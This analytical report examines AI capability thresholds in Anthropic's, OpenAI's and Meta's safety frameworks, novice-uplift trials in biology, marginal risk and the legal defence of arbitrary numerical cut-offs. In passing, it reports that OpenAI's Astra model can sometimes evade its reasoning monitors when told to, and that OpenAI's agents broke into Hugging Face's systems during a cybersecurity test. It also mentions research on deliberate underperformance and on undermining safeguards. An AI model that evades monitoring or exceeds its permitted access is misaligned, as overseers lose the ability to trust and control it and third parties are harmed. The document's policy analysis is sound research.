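Anthropic (2026) later called this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

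Anthropic had good reason to apply the ASL-3 safeguards without knowing whether the threshold had been crossed. It reports that it could run them at reasonable cost, while leaving them out could have contributed to a catastrophe. Under the decision rule for false alarms and misses, even a small probability of danger would then justify the safeguards. The same reasoning would be much harder to act on if the safeguards required stopping work on a model altogether.

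Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already excluded protection against insiders working for the most sophisticated states, and the revision extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users getting access without safeguards, more probably by jailbreaking the model than by stealing it, so the few employees able to steal it made little difference. The argument is plausible for this threat. But when a company relaxes a requirement just before having to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or making compliance easier.

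### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

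On 1 September, 25 days later, it went further. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the model does meet the Critical threshold, the first to do so. The evidence came from several sources:

- Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks.
- Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
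- In assessments led by experts, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

Both companies acted before they were sure, but only OpenAI reached a firm conclusion. The type of danger explains much of the difference. Testers can run a computer attack on their own machines and see whether it works, but for biological weapons they have to rely on partial substitutes, because they can't let a novice build one to see whether the model helped.

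OpenAI still had to use judgement. The definition requires a model to break into "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the published examples involve a browser and an operating system. These are among the most carefully defended programs in wide use, so it is reasonable to expect Astra to succeed against other systems. But the framework doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", and a company that wanted to wait could have asked for more examples.

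The safeguards were also more burdensome than Anthropic's appear to have been. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute of the activity it covers. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. These delays were only partly due to the threshold. They also followed a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test.

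OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but at first limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick models into helping with attacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI relies on classifiers and monitoring to catch the requests that Astra fails to refuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and can sometimes evade the monitors when told to. This weakens one of the safeguards that the Critical level made necessary.

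The Preparedness Framework gave little guidance on handling a Critical model, though it required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified sufficient safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online analysis of the 2025 text, had noted that responses to Critical thresholds were not yet specified. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Instead, it worked out the safeguards in August, while some development of Astra continued under stricter controls, and promised to revise the framework afterwards. OpenAI could argue that its August announcements specified the necessary safeguards before the largest run restarted, but a reader of the 2025 text might have expected a more complete halt.

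### Levels that move

Both companies have changed their capability thresholds as well as their safeguards, in some cases because they had better information. In 2024, for example, Anthropic stopped automatically requiring its stronger ASL-3 safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, because it no longer thought the threshold it had set for this ability justified them. Reaching that threshold would now lead to more tests and faster preparation.

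Anthropic's threshold for AI research has changed the most. In March 2025, the company split it into two levels. A model would reach the first if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the second if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic promised to make an "affirmative case" for any model that reached the first level, explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

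On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the first level. It added that ruling out the first level was becoming difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the first level and kept only a version of the second. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to producing the affirmative case, though its new Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

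The remaining level was also hard to define. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant a doubling in the rate of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the level would not count as reached if AI tools dramatically sped up research while other factors slowed it down and kept overall progress constant, because progress might then continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. This reading fits the threshold's purpose of marking the start of rapid self-improvement. It also means that AI could do most of a company's research without the company crossing the threshold on this condition.

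Version 3.0 also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and has moved the most demanding safeguards into the recommendations. Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it doesn't yet match.

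Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also report a reason in its favour, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced it to pause. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it would not keep. They note that the promise was never unconditional, because the earlier policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones.

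OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework removed the Low and Medium levels, which had played no practical role. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework because it did not think the risk met its definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because studying them fully requires classified information. Like Anthropic, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

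In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the framework covers only specific dangers that OpenAI has already named and can measure. OpenAI partly addresses this with a list of research subjects, including deliberate underperformance on tests and the ability to undermine safeguards, which it can't yet measure well enough to set thresholds for. But neither list would include a danger that nobody has thought of.

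Google DeepMind moved in the other direction on persuasion in September 2025, when it added a capability level for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The companies had access to much the same research, so they disagree mainly about which harms are severe enough to track and how well anyone can measure them.

### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve.

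At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. The group depends on staff to run the tests and write the reports. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in July 2026, a month before the first Astra decision. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

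In both companies, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold are also responsible for the cost of delaying it. Outside review could reduce this conflict of interest. Anthropic's policy guarantees a review only if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. The trust can also request a review. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the automated research threshold, which it describes as "difficult to operationalize".

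## Must an AI make a harm possible, or is it enough that it makes the harm easier?

A capability threshold depends on the difference between what people can do with a model and what they could do without it. Under a strict test, a model crosses the threshold only if nobody could cause the harm without it. Under a looser test, the model only has to make the harm more likely, larger, faster or cheaper.

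Suppose that 1 in 100 attempts at some attack succeeds without AI, and 2 in 100 succeed with a certain model. The model is below the threshold on the strict test, which requires it to make the harm possible, because attackers sometimes succeed without it. It may be above the threshold on the looser test, which only requires it to make the harm easier, because it doubles the success rate. Essential and enhancing computation in training differ in the same way.

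### The two tests in company policies

Meta's 2025 framework used both tests. Meta rated a model "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the company's threat scenarios, which describe how a catastrophe could happen. It rated a model "high" if the model gave significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling anyone to carry it out. Meta promised to stop developing a critical model if it could not mitigate the risk.

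The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* points out that the word "uniquely" was unclear. Meta didn't explain whether a model would still count if a second model could enable the same attack, or if a small group of human experts could design the same weapon. The Center also objects that a model had to have every ability the scenario required, so one that helped with a single important step could stay below the threshold.

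Meta has since replaced that text. Its new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* rates a model high if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario. It rates a model critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to one, or if deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned setting. The strict test therefore applies to only one of the two ways a model can be rated critical. In one of the new scenarios, an AI finds and exploits software flaws that expert teams would need a month or more to find, and does so "for significantly less cost and/or time". People can already find such flaws, so the AI would make an existing harm easier.

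OpenAI's two levels look similar. In April 2025 it described High capability as something that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical capability as something that could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". It was still using the Critical threshold when it assessed Astra in September 2026. However, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that a new framework was on the way, so the wording may change.

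The Critical level is less strict than this description suggests. A model can reach it for cyberattacks by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems without the help of skilled attackers, who already do this themselves.

Both companies require safeguards before release if a model meets the looser test. The higher level mainly determines whether precautions must begin during development.

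### The argument for the strict test

The case for the strict test can be set out in four steps:

1. Developers should have to take costly precautions only against harm that their model adds.
2. A model adds a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it.
3. If people can get the same help elsewhere, the harm would have happened anyway.
4. A model therefore adds harm only if it gives help that people can't get anywhere else.

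The first premise is reasonable for a threshold, because the purpose of a threshold is to prevent harm, and a precaution that prevents none is a burden with no benefit. Someone might object that a shopkeeper who knowingly sells a weapon to a murderer does wrong even if the shop next door would have sold it, but that is a point about blame.

The second premise is true of each individual harm but not of a kind of harm. With the success rates above, 1,000 attempts would lead to 10 successful attacks without the model and 20 with it. The model would be necessary for ten of the 20, even though nobody could say which ten and attacks of that kind had happened before. Someone who cares only about added harm should therefore count all ten, as the looser test does.

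The third premise is the weakest, because help available elsewhere may be much harder to use. A university library might contain everything a person needs to know for some task, but they might need five years of study to understand it. A model that explains the same material in a month adds a great deal. The premise holds only if the other source is about as quick, cheap and reliable as the model.

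Almost every useful tool, including search engines and telephones, makes some crime slightly easier. The strict test has the practical advantage of excluding these small effects, which a looser test with no minimum would cover. But a looser test can also exclude them by requiring an effect of a certain size, without requiring the model to be necessary for the harm.

### Three cases that divide the tests

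Suppose two companies release equally capable models. The yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1 per cent with neither model, and 3 per cent with either one or both. Withdrawing only one model would leave the risk at 3 per cent, so neither model is necessary for the increase, and each company could point to the other's model to justify its own. Yet the two models together have tripled the risk. A regulator can rule out this excuse by comparing the risk with both models to the risk with neither, and giving both companies the same duties.

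Small contributions can also add up. Imagine an attack with five steps, each of which a given attacker has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Five different AI tools each raise the chance for one step to 80 per cent. The attacker's overall chance of success is

without the tools: 0.5^5 ≈ 3 per cent

with one tool: 0.8 × 0.5^4 = 5 per cent

with all five: 0.8^5 ≈ 33 per cent

Each tool alone raises the chance 1.6-fold, and all five together raise it more than tenfold. If the threshold were a doubling, a developer who tested each tool separately would find all five below it. Meta's new framework partly allows for this, since Meta may examine how a model's risks change when someone divides a task among several models.

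The remaining case is help that matters only to novices. An expert who can already make a weapon gains little from a model, but a novice may be unable to make one without it. This matters because there are far more novices than experts. If 1 person in 100,000 would carry out a certain attack given the ability, a group of 300 specialists would probably include no such person, while a million people with basic scientific training would include about ten.

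The novice case also shows how much the strict test depends on how the harm is described. A model may be unnecessary for "an attack" but necessary for "an attack by a novice" or "an attack costing less than $10,000". Meta and OpenAI both use these narrower descriptions, tracking only "net new" outcomes, which were not already possible at the same scale, for the same kind of attacker or at the same cost. If the description is narrow enough, any large increase in ease counts as making a new harm possible, so the two tests give the same result.

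### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a more careful version of the idea that only added harm counts. They were writing about open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their *marginal risk* is the extent to which such models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. They propose assessing it in six steps:

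1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence of how much open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could strengthen the defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stressed that the six were insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but not necessarily wrong. They also assessed two threats themselves and found that open models added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt the models to depict a particular person and existing image editors required much more skill. The models added little to the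 risk from automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too.

Neither judgement depends on whether the model is necessary for the harm. People faked sexual images with ordinary software long before these models existed, so a test that counts only harms that are impossible without AI would have excluded the clearer of the two dangers.

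The judgement about software flaws depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically. Two and a half years later, Astra, a closed model, found previously unknown flaws in a carefully defended browser, so an assessment made in 2024 can't establish what open models add to the risk as they catch up with closed ones.

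Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also has no figure for how much marginal risk is too much, so it can help in choosing a threshold but isn't enough to set one.

### The moving baseline

The result of any comparison depends on what it assumes people would have without the model. If they would have a rival's model, each release makes the next one look less dangerous. In this invented example, every new model raises an attacker's chance of success by half:

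| Model | Chance of success | Uplift over the previous model | Uplift over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | | |
| First | 1.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 2.3% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Third | 3.4% | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Fourth | 5.1% | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Fifth | 7.6% | 1.5 | 7.6 |

If developers compare each model with its predecessor, no model crosses a threshold set at a doubling of risk, even though the risk has risen more than sevenfold overall. The second model crosses it if they compare each model with a world without AI.

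OpenAI avoids the problem by using a fixed baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, it compares the help a model gives novices with what they could do given unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Meta's new framework similarly compares harms with what people could do without general-purpose AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) still described the choice of baseline as an open question for the industry.

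A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. As models improve, nearly all of them will exceed what people could do in 2021, and the threshold will no longer separate the most dangerous models from the rest. A fixed baseline can also require safeguards that achieve little. If anyone can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, an attacker blocked by one company can use that model instead.

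Developers can manage these drawbacks by using a different baseline for each decision. A fixed baseline is suited to deciding whether an ability is dangerous, because a weapon doesn't become less dangerous when more people can make it. The current situation is the right baseline for deciding what a particular safeguard would accomplish. OpenAI's framework comes close to this. The company defines its biological threshold relative to a 2021 baseline, but its Safety Advisory Group also considers other developers' models and their safeguards when it judges whether OpenAI's own safeguards are sufficient.

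### When a rival releases first

The competitor clause in OpenAI's framework goes further, because it lets the company relax its safeguards in response to a rival's model. OpenAI argues that a rival model without safeguards could raise the risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. The clause adjusts only the level of safeguards, and it applies only if the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is narrower than the account in Fortune (2025), which reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

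The reasoning is partly right. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of success without AI, 3 per cent with a rival's unprotected model and 5 per cent with OpenAI's. Before the rival's release, safeguards that kept the attacker away from OpenAI's model would have lowered the chance from 5 to 1 per cent. After the release, they lower it only to 3 per cent, because the attacker switches to the rival's model. That reduction is half as large, but it may still be enough to justify the safeguards.

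The example depends on the models differing in capability. The clause permits this because a rival's model only has to reach the same level as OpenAI's, and two models can both be High while one is much more capable. The rival might also add safeguards later or withdraw a model that it hosts itself, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. The argument for relaxing safeguards is strongest when the rival's model is equally capable and its parameters are public.

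OpenAI presents the requirement to stay more protective than the rival as a way to avoid a race to the bottom, and it must share information to show that it has done so. This limits how far OpenAI can go, but the least careful developer sets the limit. If ten companies in turn relaxed their safeguards, and each raised the overall risk by 5 per cent and considered that too small to matter, the total increase would be

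1.05^10 − 1 ≈ 63 per cent

The baseline moves each time a company relaxes its safeguards, just as it does with each new model. A better clause would measure the combined increase in risk since the first company relaxed its safeguards.

### What the uplift trials found

Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving AI to some people and not to others. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies of biological attacks, and neither found that language models gave significantly better access to the necessary information than the internet alone. Models then improved quickly, and by early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was still unclear whether a novice could turn this knowledge into successful laboratory work.

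Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory biology (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus. The people judging success didn't know which group each participant was in.

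The main measure was completion of the three core tasks:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

The difference was not statistically significant. Participants with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

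Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial would have had well under a 50% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the completion rate. The result is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The study settles the strict test for these participants. Five novices completed the core tasks without AI, so AI was not necessary for a novice to complete them, regardless of how the participants with AI performed. The size of the difference between participants with and without AI matters only under the looser test.

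Studies of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of written problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate (interval 2.6 to 6.9). They often did worse than the models alone, so they were not getting the models' full benefit.

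The two trials are compatible if knowledge is only one of the obstacles in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues found that participants struggled to get accurate answers on one of the harder tasks, and that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A developer who relied on written tests would have overestimated the uplift to novices in 2025. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and more skilled users might have gained more.

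Neither trial measured how much AI helps experts in a laboratory. Experts start closer to success, so a model may enable them to do something dangerous before it enables novices to, even if novices gain more on written problems. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after their trial ended, and developers have released much stronger models since, so the trial can't show that a current model is below a threshold.

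### How large an effect is enough

Company thresholds use words such as "meaningful" and "substantially" without attaching a number to them. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the published thresholds for biology are mostly slight variations on one another.

A figure can be derived from what the safeguards cost and what they prevent. Let H be the expected yearly harm from an attack without the model, R the factor by which the model raises it, s the share of the added harm that safeguards would prevent, and K their yearly cost. The safeguards are worth having if

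H × (R − 1) × s > K

or, rearranged,

R > 1 + K ÷ (H × s)

Suppose people make one serious attempt at an attack each year, a successful attack would do $1 trillion of damage, and safeguards cost $100 million a year and prevent half of the harm AI adds. If an attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI, H is $1 billion and the safeguards are worthwhile once the uplift R exceeds 1.2. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, H is $10 million and R has to exceed 21. An uplift of 1.4 would therefore justify the safeguards in the first case but not in the second. These numbers are invented, but they show that the right threshold depends on how likely an attack is to succeed without AI, so no single ratio can serve for every harm.

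R also differs from the uplift in a trial. A trial measures how much better people do at the tasks they are given, while the risk also depends on how many people try and on steps outside the laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of Active Site's trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If the relation were linear, an uplift of 1.4 would correspond to an increase of about 10 per cent, and the upper end of Active Site's interval, 2.62, to about 40 per cent. These estimates are rough, but even a 10 per cent increase in the chance of a serious epidemic could justify cheap safeguards, and a fivefold uplift would be a strong case for expensive ones.

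For harms on this scale, a doubling of novices' success rate is a defensible working threshold for requiring safeguards before release, unless the attack would remain extremely unlikely. Such an increase would double the expected harm from people who already try, not counting anyone the model encourages to start. Since missing a real danger would do far more harm than a false alarm, a developer should have to show that the uplift is below the threshold, rather than wait for proof that it is above. Active Site's trial would not meet that standard, because the interval around its estimate includes more than a doubling. If AI made no difference and about 6.6 per cent of novices completed the core tasks, a trial would need roughly 460 people in each group, six times as many as in Active Site's, to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a doubling.

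## Is it a fault that the exact cut-off is arbitrary?

Suppose one company trains a model with 9.9 × 10^24 operations and another uses 1.01 × 10^25. The second model takes 2 per cent more computation, and the extra computation would cost about $140,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. The computation used in the largest training runs grows by that percentage in about five days. Yet the EU's AI Act presumes that only the second model poses systemic risk, so only its developer faces the stricter duties.

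The developer might object as follows:

1. A law should treat like cases alike.
2. The two models are alike in every way that matters to the Act's purpose.
3. The Act treats them very differently.
4. The Act is therefore unjust.

The second premise is hard to deny. The European Commission accepts estimates of computation that are accurate to within 30 per cent, so it may not know which of the two models took more.

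The first premise is incomplete. In *Société Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine and Others v Premier ministre* (2008), a case about carbon emissions, the European Court of Justice said that equal treatment forbids lawmakers from treating comparable situations differently, or different situations in the same way, without an objective justification. A law without any threshold would violate the second part of this principle, because it would place the same duties on a student's small model and the world's most capable model. The objection therefore succeeds only if nothing justifies treating the two models differently.

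### Measure, range and point

People who call a threshold arbitrary may mean any of three things:

- **The measure is arbitrary.** It has nothing to do with the law's purpose, as if the duties depended on the number of letters in a model's name.
- **The range is arbitrary.** Nobody can explain why the line is near 10^25 operations rather than near 10^22 or 10^28.
- **The point is arbitrary.** There are good reasons to put the line somewhere between, say, 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25, but no reason to prefer one number in that range.

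The usual defence of an arbitrary cut-off is that a line must fall somewhere. This answers an objection to the exact number, but it applies equally to 10^15 and 10^25 operations, so it can't justify the choice of range or measure. It therefore doesn't address Hooker's doubts about compute as a measure, or the disagreement over range between MIRI, which would forbid training above 10^24 operations, and Erben and colleagues, who would start the EU's stricter duties at 10^26. The example of the two models at the start of this section concerns only the exact number.

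An arbitrary cut-off does little harm to safety if it is in the right range. Under the decision rule for false alarms and misses, regulating a model and exempting it have nearly the same expected loss close to the threshold. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a 1 per cent chance of danger. Wrongly exempting a model with a 1.1 per cent chance then adds an expected loss of a tenth of a false alarm, while exempting one with a 12 per cent chance adds that of 11 false alarms. A regulator should therefore worry much more about being wrong by a factor of ten than by 2 per cent.

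A developer just above the threshold must still meet all the duties, even if its model adds little to the danger. This is an objection about fairness between companies, and it is more serious the heavier the duties are.

### The paradox of the heap

The objection resembles the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain to something that isn't a heap never makes it one. It seems to follow that no amount of sand is a heap.

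For AI, the argument might begin with a harmless model trained with 10^22 operations. If adding 2 per cent more computation can never make a harmless model dangerous, then a model trained with 10^27 operations must be harmless too, because about 580 such steps lead from one to the other.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the argument when it is applied to words such as "heap". Timothy Williamson, for example, holds that a sharp boundary exists but we can't know where it is. The mistake is easier to find if danger is a matter of probability, because small increases add up. On the illustrative curve used earlier for the decision rule, the chance that a model is dangerous rises from about 0.005 per cent at 10^22 operations to 50 per cent at 10^27. The step from 9.9 × 10^24 to 1.01 × 10^25 raises it only from 1.78 to 1.81 per cent.

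The developer's objection therefore applies equally to any other threshold. If legislators accepted it, they could only regulate every model or none.

Legislators can't avoid a sharp line by using a vague term, such as "highly capable model". The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott shows why in *Vagueness in Law* (2000). He imagines a million people on trial for playing music so loud that it causes serious distress. The first played it at a deafening volume, each of the others played it imperceptibly more quietly than the one before, and the last person's music was barely audible. The court must convict the first and acquit the last, so at some point it must treat two almost identical defendants differently. Under a vague law, a judge draws this line after the defendants have acted, so they could not have known where it would be.

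A precise threshold can also depend on a vague word. President Biden's threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. Pistillo and colleagues note that verifying how much of a model's training data consisted of such sequences may be technically difficult. A developer with mixed data could have known exactly how much compute it had used and still been unsure which threshold applied.

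### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a precise test, such as a speed limit, a *rule*, and a test that needs judgement, such as "drive with reasonable care", a *standard*. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argues that they differ mainly in when someone works out what the law requires. Legislators do this before anyone acts if the law is a rule, and judges or officials do it afterwards if it is a standard. A rule usually takes more work to design but less to follow and enforce, so it works better for situations that arise often.

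If a good rule costs more to design than a standard but saves money on each model it covers, it is worth having once the total savings exceed the extra design cost. Suppose the research for the rule adds $5 million, and the rule saves each developer and the regulator a combined $100,000 in legal and expert work per model. The rule then pays for itself after 50 models. Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, and Kumar and Manning expect 165 by the end of 2028. At these invented costs, the rule would not have paid for itself by mid-2025 but would do so by the end of 2028.

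Timing strengthens the case for a rule. If an official applies a standard only after training, it is too late to set how well the developer must guard the model during training.

Pistillo and colleagues describe how courts could use compute without any threshold. If a model caused harm and the victims sued, a judge could treat the model's training compute as one sign of whether the developer should have foreseen the harm. A 2 per cent difference in compute would then not change the outcome. But the developer would not learn what care the law had required until after the harm, and courts in different places might disagree.

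Frederick Schauer, a philosopher of law, argues in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that every rule gives the wrong result in some cases, because it relies on a generalisation that is not always true. Officials could avoid these results by ignoring the rule whenever it fails to serve its purpose, but then they would be deciding every case by the purpose, and the rule would have no effect on their decisions. Anyone who wants the benefits of a rule therefore has to accept some wrong results.

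One benefit of a fixed rule is that it limits what officials can do. An official who can call any model "highly capable" could use that power against a company the government dislikes, or spare one it favours. A threshold of 10^25 operations leaves less room for this.

### Why the numbers are powers of ten

Proposed thresholds are usually powers of ten, though nothing about AI suggests that they should be. Pistillo and colleagues list proposals at 10^21, 10^23, 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 operations. A rare exception is a provision of SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, that would have covered some fine-tuned versions of large models from 3 × 10^25 operations.

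The economist Thomas Schelling offered a possible explanation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place. Many chose Grand Central Station, which was no better than other places, because they expected the other person to think of it too. Schelling called such a solution a *focal point*. He observed that negotiators often settle on round numbers for the same reason, and that armies keep to limits both sides can recognise, such as a river or a complete ban on a weapon.

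European negotiators, who considered levels between 10^21 and 10^26, may have found it easier to agree on a power of ten than on a number such as 1.4 × 10^25. No record shows that they reasoned this way. They may have thought their evidence was too weak to support a more precise number, which would also be a good reason to round.

Rounding the best threshold to the nearest power of ten changes it by a factor of at most √10, or about 3.2. The compute used in the largest training runs grows by that factor in about ten months. The rounding error is also much smaller than the hundredfold disagreement between MIRI and Erben et al.

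A focal point, such as a round number, is more useful in a treaty than in a national law. A parliament can enforce any number it votes for, but countries or rival companies have to keep agreeing on one. If they raise a limit of 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^24 to suit one of them, the next request for an exception will be harder to refuse.

The same attraction could mislead developers who negotiate a limit on pretraining loss. Pachocki expects major new abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. A perplexity of exactly 2, or one bit per token, falls within that range, so it would be a natural limit to choose. But its roundness is not evidence of danger at that point, and the equivalent limit would not be a round number if the developers split text into tokens differently.

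### How courts review numerical lines

The best-known judicial defence of arbitrary cut-offs is a dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisville Gas Co. v. Coleman* (1928). Kentucky charged a tax of 20 cents per $100 to record a mortgage but exempted loans that matured within five years, so a 59-month loan was exempt and a 60-month loan was taxed in full. A gas company that had issued thirty-year bonds paid $37,610 under protest and sued to recover it.

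Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes would have upheld the tax. He wrote that the law has to draw a line between extremes such as night and day or childhood and maturity, and that any exact line looks arbitrary to someone who overlooks the need for one. Because logic can't determine where the line belongs, he thought judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

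Holmes was one of four dissenters, and he mostly defended Kentucky's choice of cut-off. The majority of the U.S. Supreme Court objected instead to using the length of a loan to decide whether to tax it. They held that length had no reasonable relation to the purpose of the tax, and that taxing only the shorter loans would have been equally unconstitutional.

Justice Louis Brandeis answered the majority with evidence that the length of a loan was a proxy for the kind of loan. He estimated that 90 to 95 per cent of short-term mortgage loans in Kentucky were promissory notes, many of them for less than $300, which tax officials could trace to the lender. Long-term loans were usually large business bonds, whose owners often escaped other taxes. Brandeis also described how legislators had settled on five years as the cut-off. A commission proposed three, the House of Representatives changed it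 to five, the Senate changed it back to three, and the House prevailed. He accepted that well-informed people could reasonably disagree about the number.

Holmes had more success in *Dominion Hotel, Inc. v. Arizona* (1919), where he wrote for the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court. Arizona limited the working hours of women in hotels but exempted certain railway restaurants. The Court upheld the law, reasoning that a legislature may leave some cases out if a "mathematically exact" rule would do the public more harm. American courts have since moved much closer to Holmes's position on economic laws, and they would very probably accept California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

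Government agencies usually have to give better reasons than legislatures. In *WJG Telephone v. FCC* (1982), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to agencies, held that an agency may use informed judgement when it has to draw a line, but may not choose a number without any basis. *Chem-Haulers Inc v. Interstate Commerce Commission*, a case about a transport company's application to expand its services, likewise holds that an agency may not define "substantiality" by whim.

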